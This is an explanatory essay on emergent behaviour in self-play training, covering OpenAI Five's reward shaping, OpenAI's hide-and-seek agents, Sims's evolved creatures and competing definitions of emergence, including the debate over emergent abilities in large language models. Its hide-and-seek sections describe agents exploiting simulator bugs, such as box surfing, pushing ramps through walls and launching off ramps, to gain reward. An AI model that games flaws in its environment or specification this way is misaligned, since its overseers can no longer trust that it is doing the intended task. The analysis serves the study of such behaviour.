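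In 2018, the professional commentator Blitz compared the system to five selfless players. No entry in the table rewards any particular act of teamwork, but a high τ rewards selfless play in general, so the designers had encouraged something like it. They did not expect the system to cooperate with people, since it had trained only in teams of its own copies. When OpenAI tried mixed teams in 2019, it was surprised by how well they worked. The commentator Sheever recalled an AI-controlled teammate dying while trying to help her hero. This is only an anecdote, but the behaviour resembles the sacrifice that a high τ rewards.

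### How the play developed

In the earliest games, the heroes wandered around the map. OpenAI reports that after several hours of training they kept to lanes and collected gold from creeps, and that after several days they moved between lanes to gain an advantage. By June 2018 the system, which was trained without human games, often gave up the lane easiest for it to defend in order to control the enemy's equivalent lane. Professionals had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years, and Blitz said he had learned it from a professional team after eight years of play.

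Berner and colleagues report that the system at first favoured large group fights over collecting resources. It either gained an early lead and won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. Later it concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered gold. The final version moved its heroes around the map more often than people do, attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and used items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save.

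This description rests mainly on comments from human players. Berner and colleagues warn that the style is "difficult to analyze rigorously" and was probably influenced by the shaped reward. The reward table suggests that τ may have contributed, because at a τ of 1 a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate collects the gold. A weaker hero therefore loses nothing by leaving it to a stronger one. τ rose over the same months in which resources became more concentrated, but no experiment isolated its effect.

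The attacks by wounded heroes are harder to explain this way. The health reward is curved, so losing the last quarter of a hero's health subtracts about 0.93, while losing the first quarter subtracts only 0.25. Dying subtracts another 1. These penalties favour caution near death. The reward table fixed their size, but the network must have learned through self-play which fights offered expected gains large enough to outweigh them.

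The rules could also shape the system's style. Until August 2018, OpenAI's matches gave every hero a private courier that enemies could not kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the system's characteristic high-pressure style to this rule, because a steady supply of healing items let wounded heroes keep attacking. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier less than a week before the world championship but kept training the same network. Berner and colleagues found that the later style retained many features of the early one, so some of the aggression that OG faced may have been left over from the old rule.

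Irpan noticed another unusual habit, early "buybacks", in which a player pays gold to bring a dead hero back at once. He couldn't tell whether this was a good idea that people had overlooked or just odd play. Both explanations are consistent with the reward table. A hero earned reward for gaining gold but lost none for spending it, so a buyback could reduce reward only indirectly, by leaving less gold for items.

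### Five heroes in one lane

During development, the designers noticed that all five heroes had started staying together in one lane and fighting anyone who approached. This brought quick rewards, but the team missed the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. The designers considered it a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves even though a very different strategy would do better.

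The designers responded by assigning each hero at random to one or more lanes in each training game and penalising it for leaving those lanes early in the game. In the final table, the penalty was 0.15 per second, so 33 seconds in the wrong lane roughly cancelled the reward for winning. In matches, they allowed every hero into all lanes. The penalty was meant only to expose the network to a wider range of games.

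Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the lane assignments and found little difference, so the system might have abandoned the habit without them. The designers had correctly spotted an undesirable behaviour and had a reasonable explanation for it, but only a controlled comparison could show whether their remedy was needed. Training was so expensive that they chose many other details without such a comparison.

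They had also underestimated what training could teach in the case of "creep blocking", walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them down. They had used a special reward to teach this to their earlier one-against-one bot. Then a team member left a two-against-two version training while he was on holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without any reward for it.

### Training on wins alone

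To find out how much the shaped reward contributed, Berner and colleagues did a smaller training run with only the reward for winning or losing. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour, so that a win 45 minutes away would still count for nearly half its value. This run reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play rates 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 per cent of games. OpenAI's hand-written script, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored roughly 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254.

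The run beat the scripted opponent consistently but needed far more games than a comparable run with the shaped reward. It was weaker early in the game, when the final result provides the least guidance, but it learned to coordinate fights late in the game. So at least this form of teamwork did not depend on rewards for gold, towers or kills.

OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in the one-against-one game. A bot that learned only from wins and losses trained about ten times more slowly and reached a semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 compared with 90 for the best bot trained on the shaped reward. In both experiments the extra rewards made learning much faster, but neither shows whether a bot trained on wins alone would have caught up with enough computation or developed the same style of play.

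The extra rewards could also hide improvements. While investigating a fault, a team member set 128 of the trained network's weights to zero, and the modified version won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Training had not found this change, probably because the shaped reward stayed about the same even though the system won more often.

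## Hide-and-seek: how each side's strategy sets the other a new task

OpenAI Five's added rewards make it hard to tell which of its tactics came from self-play. This is easier to judge in a 2019 experiment by another OpenAI team, which trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them almost entirely for seeing their opponents or staying out of sight. The agents still learned to build shelters, climb over walls with ramps and ride on top of boxes. None of these skills was rewarded directly, and most were useless until the other side changed its play.

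### Autocurricula

In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks, normally designed by a person, in which each task prepares the learner for the next. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "autocurriculum" for a series of tasks that learning agents create for one another. The paper begins with a single-player version of Go, in which the player places black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this trivial puzzle into Go.

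Leibo and colleagues define a "challenge" as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. In a zero-sum game, one player creates a challenge by switching to a strategy that has a different best reply. Once the opponent has learned that reply, the first player may need a new strategy too. This table uses invented figures to show how the process could work in hide-and-seek. Each figure is the share of the game that the hiders spend out of sight.

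| Hiders' strategy | Seekers only chase | Seekers fetch a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Run away | 30% | 35% |
| Build a fort | 90% | 40% |
| Lock the ramps away, then build a fort | 85% | 85% |

Seekers do slightly worse if they fetch a ramp when the hiders run, because fetching it wastes time. Once the hiders build forts, the same ramp cuts the hiders' time out of sight from 90 to 40 per cent, so training starts to favour ramp use, which it used to discourage. Hiders that lock the ramps away lose five points against seekers that only chase, but gain 45 against seekers that use ramps. These differences come from the change of opponent, since the rules and the reward stay the same throughout.

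An autocurriculum also helps with exploration. A learning agent usually has to try actions that look worse than the best it has found so far, in case one turns out to be better. In an autocurriculum, even an agent that always does what has worked best meets unfamiliar situations, because its opponent keeps changing. Leibo and colleagues warn that the sequence may not produce anything new, since players of a game like rock-paper-scissors can cycle through the same strategies forever. Their paper is a theoretical argument with examples from evolution and Go, and it reports no new experiments.

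### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

Researchers had produced such arms races long before they had this name for them. Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, showed creatures made of blocks that had evolved inside a computer, some of them by competing for a cube. After eight simulated seconds, a creature at distance d from the cube, with a rival at distance D, scored

1 + (D - d)/(D + d)

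If two creatures were at distances of 1 and 3 from the cube, the nearer one scored 1.5 and the other 0.5, so a creature could gain by reaching the cube or by keeping its rival away. The highest-scoring fifth of each population survived and produced altered offspring. Some creatures evolved to shove their rivals aside, some covered the cube with their bodies, and some batted it away with one arm and caught it with the other. In some runs, the lead passed back and forth between two separately breeding populations. In another run, one population found a good strategy early and the other never caught up, so competition alone does not guarantee an arms race.

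In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of evolution and gave their agents fixed bodies, either a four-legged "ant" with eight motorised joints or a humanoid with 17. The agents played four two-player games.

| Game | Aim | Some of the skills learned |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | reach the far side before an opponent coming the other way | blocking, toppling the opponent with a leg |
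| You Shall Not Pass | one player tries to cross, the other to stop it without falling over | blocking with raised hands, ducking underneath |
| Sumo | knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | a stable stance, butting with the head, sidestepping a charge |
| Kick and Defend | score or save a penalty kick | high kicks, quick feints to left and right, saves with hands and legs |

Agents usually gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a loss. Bansal and colleagues concluded from these games, and from earlier ones such as Go, that self-play can produce behaviour "far more complex than the environment itself". They reason that an agent's opponent is part of its environment, so the environment becomes more demanding as the opponent improves, although nobody has added anything to the program. The paper doesn't measure the complexity of either the behaviour or the environment,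 and a humanoid body in simulated physics is complicated even without an opponent. The claim is more convincing if "environment" means only the rules and the reward.

The agents also needed an extra reward at the start, because an agent that moves at random almost never kicks a ball past a defender and so has few or no wins to learn from. For the first 10 to 15 per cent of training, the researchers rewarded basics such as standing and moving towards the goal, gradually reducing this reward to zero. When they kept it throughout training, the wrestlers merely stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained mostly on winning and losing clearly beat them.

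The final reward sometimes depended on more than winning or losing. In Kick and Defend, a successful defender earned 500 extra points if it had touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing, because the researchers found that these bonuses made its play look more realistic. The defender's saves with its hands are therefore less surprising than the kicker's feints, which no part of the reward directly encouraged.

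Bansal and colleagues also tested an agent trained in sumo wrestling in simulated wind, which it had not encountered in training. In the weakest wind, it stayed upright for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. At least some of what the wrestler had learned from being pushed by an opponent also helped it stay upright in wind.

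### The rules of OpenAI's game

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, added movable objects to this kind of contest. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. At each step, an agent could push itself in any direction and turn. It could also grab an object in front of it, which attached the object to the agent, or lock the object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

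Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and -1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The only other part of the reward was a penalty of -10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

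All the agents used copies of one network, trained with PPO, the method also used for OpenAI Five. Each agent had its own memory, chose its actions independently, and received the positions of objects and other agents only when they were within a 135-degree cone in front of it and nothing blocked the view. During training, a second network estimated future reward from the full state of the arena, including what was hidden from the agents. When the second network lacked this extra information, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

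The designers didn't reward the agents for using tools, but they supplied ramps that agents could climb, boxes that fitted together into walls, and a lock that the other team couldn't open. These tools made some strategies much easier to find than others.

### Six stages

The agents' strategies changed in six stages. The counts are running totals, in games.

| Stage | Games | New behaviour | What made it worthwhile |
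|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | from the start | hiders run away and seekers follow | the reward itself |
| Forts | 25 million | hiders lock boxes together or against walls and shelter inside | seekers could catch hiders in the open |
| Ramps | 100 million | seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | chasing no longer worked against forts |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | seekers were getting into the forts |
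| Box surfing | 380 million | seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | seekers could no longer bring a ramp to the fort |
| Surf defence | 458 million | hiders lock all the boxes before building | any loose box could carry a seeker |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from Baker and colleagues. All the counts are approximate. In describing the stages, Baker and colleagues put ramp defence at about 110 million games, but elsewhere they say it took 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training. Baker told Thor Benson of the news site Inverse (2019) that the whole run took five days, with about 4,000 games running at once. The later stages also depended on large-scale training and on arenas that varied from game to game.

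The gaps between stages varied widely. Seekers needed about 75 million games to learn to counter forts, while hiders needed only ten million to learn to counter ramps. One likely reason is that the hiders already knew how to move and lock objects and only had to apply this to the ramps. A seeker had to find a ramp, drag it to the right wall, climb it and drop down on the other side, and it earned no extra reward until it had done all four. Box surfing requires an even longer chain of actions and took another 270 million games.

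A simpler version of the arena provides good evidence that pressure from the seekers, rather than a fixed order of skills, produced the ramp defence. This version had a single room in one corner, and agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders learned to pull the ramp into the room and then block the doors with boxes. They faced the same threat as in the main game but developed a different defence because the rules allowed different actions.

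Rewards did not always reflect new skills. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking them all. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a lone hider during preparation, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

In *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams*, Deka and Sycara (2020) found a similar sequence in a shooting game, training the agents on one laptop in a day or two. Five guards defended a fort against five attackers. The guards first learned to fire continuously in front of the fort, and the attackers then came in from the sides. When the guards spread out to stop this, most of the attackers began to advance on the right while one waited on the left and slipped in. The guards then spread out more widely. Because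 the reward mixed individual and team results, this game tests what agents learn without specific rewards less cleanly than hide-and-seek does. But it shows that an arms race can go through several stages without hundreds of millions of games.

### How a box can be surfed

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The hiders had apparently taken away the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. But seekers could still climb a locked ramp, even though they couldn't move it. A seeker could drag a loose box to the edge of the arena, climb the locked ramp and step onto the box, which was too high to climb from the ground.

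The next step depended on how OpenAI's simulator handled movement. The "move" action applied a force directly to the agent, whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore grab it, ride it across the floor to the fort, and jump in. A person couldn't do this with a real box, because their feet would push it backwards as hard as their hands pulled it forwards.

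The designers had written the move and grab actions, so everything that made surfing possible was in the code before training began. But they had not foreseen what agents could do by combining the two actions with a ramp and a box. OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported", and Baker told Benson that surfing was probably the biggest surprise.

### Inventions or faults in the specification?

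Surfing was one of several ways the agents exploited defects in the simulator. OpenAI described three others, as reported by Packt Hub. Before the designers penalised leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly. Hiders also used a flaw in how the simulator handled contact between objects to remove the ramps from the arena. Benson says they did this by pushing the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them upwards.

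Sims had met the same problem. His first physics simulator calculated motion accurately enough for ordinary movements, but his swimming creatures evolved ways to exploit its errors. His jumping creatures found a bug in the collision code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes both cases and points out that such exploits are surprising almost by definition, since the researcher usually doesn't know the bug exists. Sims closed one loophole in his cube contests by making tall creatures start further back, so that they could not win simply by falling over onto the cube.

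DeepMind (2020) argues that a task's specification includes the training environment as well as the reward. By this definition, surfing resulted from a faulty specification, even though the reward was exactly what the designers intended. The seekers were supposed to find the hiders, and surfing helped them do it. But DeepMind also places welcome and unwelcome solutions on a single spectrum, with no objective way to separate them, which would make it a matter of judgement to call the forts inventions and the surfing a bug.

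One practical test is whether a strategy would still work if the designers corrected the simulator. Forts and ramps would, but surfing on boxes, launching off ramps and pushing ramps through walls would not. Baker and colleagues hoped that such training would eventually produce skills for the physical world, where a robot could not move by surfing on a box. However, the forts relied on agents locking boxes in place with a touch so that the other team could not move them, which is also impossible with real boxes. The lock counts as legitimate because the designers included it deliberately. The test therefore depends on the designers' intentions as well as on physics, and those intentions may be unclear even to the designers. Baker and colleagues present surfing as the fifth stage of the agents' progress and later list it among the exploits that future environments should prevent.

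Correcting the physics would not have prevented every unexpected strategy. In another game, seekers earned reward for collecting food and hiders for keeping it from them. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed, while the third followed at a distance and then fetched a box to close the trap. Baker and colleagues call this "completely surprising". The strategy broke no rule and earned the hiders their reward, but it did not produce the large forts that the game was meant to encourage.

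An autocurriculum can also pass the effects of a fault from one side to the other. The hiders learned to lock all the boxes because the seekers were exploiting the movement rule. Locking boxes is realistic behaviour, so someone who examined only the trained hiders would see nothing wrong with it. If the designers had fixed the rule after training, the hiders would still have spent time locking every box against a threat that no longer existed, at least until further training removed the habit.

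The word "invention" may also suggest more insight than the agents had. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether this kind of work aims to fit agents to one particular niche or to give them the human ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Surfing emerged 270 million games after ramp defence, which suggests that the agents were being fitted to a niche. The seekers learned the strategy by trial and error over many games, and there is no evidence that any of them worked it out during a single game.

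Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their environment allows a limited range of strategies and will probably not produce any beyond the six stages. This is plausible, because seekers have nothing left to climb or ride once the hiders have locked every ramp and box in a safe place. The estimate is still uncertain, since they had also expected the fourth stage to be the last. Leibo and colleagues had left open whether autocurricula could supply enough variety to spare researchers from designing new tasks. In hide-and-seek, at least, that variety seems to depend on what the designers put into the arena.

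## Which of these behaviours count as emergent

Baker and colleagues count all six stages of hide-and-seek, including surfing, as emergent. So far, "emergent" has meant that nobody scripted, demonstrated or specifically rewarded the behaviour. By that standard, almost everything AlphaGo Zero did was emergent, because its reward depended only on who won. The word needs a stricter definition to be of much use, and researchers in several fields have proposed one.

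### Surprise to someone who knows the design

Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in programs and robots. By the 1990s its researchers were using "emergent" so freely that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for it in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999). A designer describes how the parts of a system interact locally. An observer who knows this design then describes the behaviour of the whole system in different terms. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

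Langton's ant, which walks on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test for emergence. It turns left on a black cell and right on a white one, and flips the colour of each cell it lands on. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating strip that extends indefinitely in one direction. If a robot is programmed to seek walls and avoid obstacles and ends up following walls, its behaviour fails the test, because anyone who knows those two rules can predict it.

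Whether a behaviour counts as emergent can change even if the system does not. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules form convincing flocks, which was a clear case of emergence in 1987. Ronald and colleagues suggest that the flocks may no longer qualify, because graphics programmers are now so used to the technique. People are also easily surprised, so Ronald and Sipper (2001) stress how hard it is for the observer to reconcile the behaviour with the design.

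Under the refined test, AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences count as emergent more clearly than surfing does, although surfing surprised the designers more. Surfing is easy to understand once they know that an agent can push itself along without touching the ground. Nobody has an equally short explanation of why AlphaGo Zero came to play one corner sequence more often than another.

### Derivable only by running the system

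Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines emergence without reference to an observer. In a system with many small parts and a rule for how they change, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, "but only by simulation".

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of living and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. It is easy to see from these rules that a two-by-two block will never change. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and as far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find this out was to go through the steps. On his definition, if no shortcut exists, even a being with unlimited calculating speed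 would have to simulate the pattern. *Varieties of Emergence* defines the same term by what is unexpected given the low-level principles, which is closer to the surprise test.

In self-play, the parts are the network's weights and the contents of the simulated game. The rule is the game's code together with the training procedure, and the outside conditions include the initial weights and every random number used later. Fort building is weakly emergent if only running the training could establish that it would appear. Repeating the run on another computer wouldn't count as a shortcut.

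Hide-and-seek offers some evidence for this. Training worked with batches of 32,000 chunks of experience, but runs with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. When Baker and colleagues varied the arenas less, fewer stages appeared, and the hiders sometimes learned to run around using boxes as movable shields. Neither result is apparent from the game's rules. This doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, but Bedau had no such proof for the R pentomino either, and he argues that claims of weak emergence can rest on empirical support.

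Weakly emergent behaviour can become predictable after repeated runs. Researchers can run many random Game of Life grids, measure how often a "glider" (a small travelling pattern) soon appears, and use that frequency to estimate the chance of one soon appearing in the next random grid. Repeated training runs can support forecasts in the same way.

### New regularities at a larger scale

The physicist Philip Anderson gave this tradition its slogan in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that "different" refers to new large-scale quantities and the rules that connect them. A physicist can describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, or by a few bulk properties such as mass and pressure. The bulk properties are emergent because this shorter description still predicts what the water will do.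 Emergence in this sense needn't be sudden or surprising.

Krakauer and colleagues think that most claims of emergence in language models fail this standard. Besides good test results, they require a researcher to find simplified variables inside the network that explain the behaviour without reference to individual weights. They distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts with simple rules produce complex structure, as in a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain or a language model extracts its structure from a complex environment. They would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it into the system.

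Self-play has features of both categories. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and the rules of Go are short, so its knowledge came out of a simple system. But training adjusted every weight individually, as it does in a language model. That training rewarded winning, and it favoured particular corner openings only to the extent that they helped to win. Krakauer and colleagues' objection therefore applies fully to AlphaGo Zero's strength but only partly to its openings.

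The agents' fort-building can be described briefly: hiders lock boxes together and shelter inside. It is less clear whether the network contains anything corresponding to "shelter". When Baker and colleagues gave trained agents the new task of building a shelter around a cylinder, the agents learned it slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although both reached the same final reward. The researchers suspect that the network's skills are too entangled to reuse easily. If so, the forts are a regularity in how the agents play, but not yet evidence that the network has a general concept of shelter.

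### Abilities that only large models have

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) also starts from Anderson but defines emergence by model size. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more scored much higher. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the 175-billion-weight version did no better than chance when given one example. Its makers suggested that the network's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later did better than chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of design.

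Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring could be producing the jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p^5, and the expected number of wrong digits is 5(1-p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of perfect answers rises from 3 per cent to 17 per cent to 59 per cent. At p = 0.3 that share is only 0.2 per cent, so the model would probably get no answers right on a 100-question test.

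Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the corrections each answer needed, and the sudden improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92 per cent of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give either full marks or none.

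Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that a continuous measure of error improved while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which those scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur in classification tasks, which have no partly correct answers to overlook. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a multiple-choice score is itself all-or-nothing, since it ignores how much probability the model gave to the right option.

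Later studies found thresholds that are harder to attribute to scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and mathematics problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exam sets, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, which is better evidence for a delayed start than for a sudden leap. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough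 layers. That threshold is real, but one task doesn't show that most reported jumps have the same cause.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation for sudden jumps in ability, and it is especially relevant to self-play. On some tasks, training runs that differ only in their random starting point either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The success rate rises gradually with model size, but the most common result switches abruptly from failure to success, so someone who trains only one model of each size will probably see a jump. After OpenAI Five's ten-month run, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch, and it won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. But two runs are too few to show how reliably any particular behaviour appears.

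*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed ability persists when the scoring method, test questions and prompt change, and whether a mechanism explains it. Krakauer and colleagues would not accept even a real jump as sufficient evidence of emergence. A program missing its last control loop does nothing useful until someone adds the loop, but adding it need not create a new kind of organisation.

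Sometimes an all-or-nothing score is the right one. A hide-and-seek seeker that gets a ramp to the fort but doesn't drop down inside still catches nobody, so the jump from failure to success is real for someone who needs to know whether the fort is safe. Continuous measures are also useful because they can show the earlier steps improving. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps for a similar reason, since the reward alone did not show which skills were changing.

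### Four questions about six behaviours

People who call a behaviour emergent may mean that the reward didn't specify it, that nobody scripted or demonstrated it, that the designers didn't expect it, or that nobody could have derived it without running the training. A behaviour often meets some of these criteria but not others.

| Behaviour | Did the reward name it? | Did people script or demonstrate it? | Did the designers expect it? | Could anyone have derived it without running the training? |
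|---|---|---|---|---|
| New corner sequences in Go | no | no | not these particular ones | no known way |
| Last-hitting in Dota 2 | almost: it rewarded the gold | no | yes | yes, for practical purposes |
| Five heroes grouping in one lane | no, but it gave quick rewards | no | apparently not | the temptation, but not the outcome |
| Scripted item builds in Dota 2 | no | yes, scripted | yes | yes, by reading the script |
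| Fort building | no | no | probably, in outline | that it would work, but not that agents would learn it |
| Box surfing | no | no | no | that it was possible, but not that agents would learn it |

Last-hitting means landing the blow that kills a creep, which earns the hero gold. OpenAI Five's designers had rewarded gold directly, so last-hitting was one step away from a rewarded result, whereas a corner sequence in Go can be more than a hundred moves away from one. Whether a reward specifies a behaviour is therefore a matter of degree. Nobody could prove beforehand that the network would learn to last-hit, but the incentive was so immediate that it was safe to predict.

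The item builds show why behaviour alone is not enough to judge whether something is emergent. OpenAI Five bought sensible items, but Berner and colleagues had written the order of purchases by hand. A spectator who didn't know this could not tell the purchases from a learned habit, and might credit the network with the choice.

Grouping is harder to classify. Someone who studied the rewards might have foreseen both the quick gains from fighting together and the losses from neglecting the other lanes. But they couldn't have told from the reward table which would influence a half-trained network more.

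"Deriving" a behaviour can mean working out that it is possible or predicting that agents will learn it. Anyone can work out that a ring of locked boxes blocks the view, and a programmer who suspected surfing could have confirmed from the movement code that it was possible. But neither could have established that the agents would find these strategies, or how many games they would need. The designers presumably had some kind of barricade in mind, since they supplied boxes that lock.

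The competing definitions classify the same behaviours differently. Surfing is emergent if the test is whether the designers were surprised, but forts may not be. On a strict reading of Bedau, all the learned behaviours in the table may qualify, even last-hitting, because being able to forecast a behaviour safely doesn't mean being able to derive it. Krakauer and colleagues would want to see what had changed inside the network before accepting any of them as emergent. Wei and colleagues' definition requires a comparison between smaller and larger models, so it can't be applied to a single training run.

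### One network on both sides

Many accounts of emergence concern interacting parts, and it isn't clear that AlphaGo Zero had more than one agent. A single network chose the moves for both colours and learned from both sides' results, so it could be described as one program practising alone.

Go has two players with opposite rewards. Whenever training changes how the network plays Black, it also changes the opponent that the network faces as White. In the solitary version of Go that Leibo and colleagues describe, the task stays the same however well the player does. Neither side could produce a corner sequence alone, because Black's third move makes sense only as an answer to White's second.

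Counting players and learners separately clears up the confusion. AlphaGo Zero had two players and one learner. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, up to six players shared one learner. Baker and colleagues also gave each agent its own weights, and all six stages still appeared, although the agents needed more experience to reach them. At least in that game, the arms race depended on opposing players, not on how many networks were learning.

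AlphaGo Zero's self-play therefore involves two players but only one learning system. Its corner sequences can count as products of interaction, but they are not evidence that separately trained systems would settle on the same conventions. During self-play, the network also never faced an opponent with a different style of play.

### Ignorance, and the risk of calling everything emergent

If emergence means surprise, then whether a behaviour is emergent depends on what the observer knows, as Ronald and colleagues acknowledge. When DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero had "discovered new knowledge", the knowledge was new compared with what people already knew about Go. If people had played Go differently in the past, different sequences of moves would have counted as new.

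The other three questions don't depend on the observer in this way. The reward and the scripts are written down, so anyone with access can check them. On Bedau's account, whether a derivation shorter than the training run exists is a mathematical fact, even if nobody knows the answer and it is hard to establish.

Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who define emergence as a departure from the observer's model should write down what they expect before judging whether a behaviour is emergent. Otherwise, in hindsight, surfing can seem obvious, or a result that the designers had half expected can seem astonishing.

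A definition can also be so loose that everything a system learns is emergent. Bedau accepts that his may apply widely, even to a knife's ability to slice bread, which may be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules. He leaves it to researchers to pick out the cases worth studying. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that they have a description shorter than a full list of their details. The exact values of a trained network's weights can be impossible to derive without running the training, but they are not emergent in this sense if no shorter description of them exists. "The hiders lock the ramps before building a fort" meets the condition because it is a short description that covers a great many games.

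Last-hitting doesn't count as emergent because it is closely connected to the reward, even though it is as compressible as surfing. Krakauer and colleagues note that in systems that learn, people often replace "emerged" with "learned" or "trained". That works for last-hitting, but calling surfing "learned" leaves out that neither the reward nor the designers' plans pointed to it.

### A definition for self-play

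From here on, a behaviour is emergent if it meets three conditions:

- It is a recurring pattern that people can describe more briefly than by listing every action.
- No reward, script or example specifies it, whether directly or through one obvious step such as the gold from a last hit.
- Nobody could have established from the design alone that training would produce it.

A behaviour can count as emergent without being surprising. The new corner sequences in Go, the forts and surfing all qualify, while last-hitting and the item builds do not. Grouping in one lane also qualifies, though less clearly, because the quick rewards for fighting made it easier to foresee. The Go sequences meet the third condition because no shortcut is known, so their classification could change if someone found one.

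For an overseer, the most important question is whether anyone could have derived the behaviour without running the training. If not, reading the design will not be enough, and someone has to watch the system as it learns. Checking the reward and the scripts is also worthwhile, because it takes little effort, can be done before training, and identifies behaviour that needs no further explanation. The designers' expectations matter less, because designers can expect a harmful behaviour or be surprised by a harmless one, such as a corner sequence. But if a team's written forecasts keep failing, an overseer has good reason to distrust its next one.

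An overseer can also check what the design makes possible without knowing what the agents will learn. In hide-and-seek, a careful check of the movement code before the first game could have shown that surfing was possible.

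## What can be predicted before training, and what cannot

Knowing what a design makes possible isn't enough to predict which of many workable strategies an agent will learn, and the reward often doesn't determine this either. It is much easier to predict how strong the agent will become and, in some cases, the order in which it will learn things.

### Why the objective leaves the strategy open

Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, is small enough to show the problem exactly. Two players each put one chip in the pot, receive a jack, a queen or a king, and may bet one more chip. Suppose the first player has the jack, which can't win a showdown. Checking, and folding if the opponent bets, loses one chip. Betting is a bluff, which wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses two if the opponent calls. An opponent with the king always calls. If an opponent with the queen calls with probability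 q, the bluff earns on average

½ × (-2) + ½ × [q × (-2) + (1-q) × 1] = -1 + (1-3q)/2

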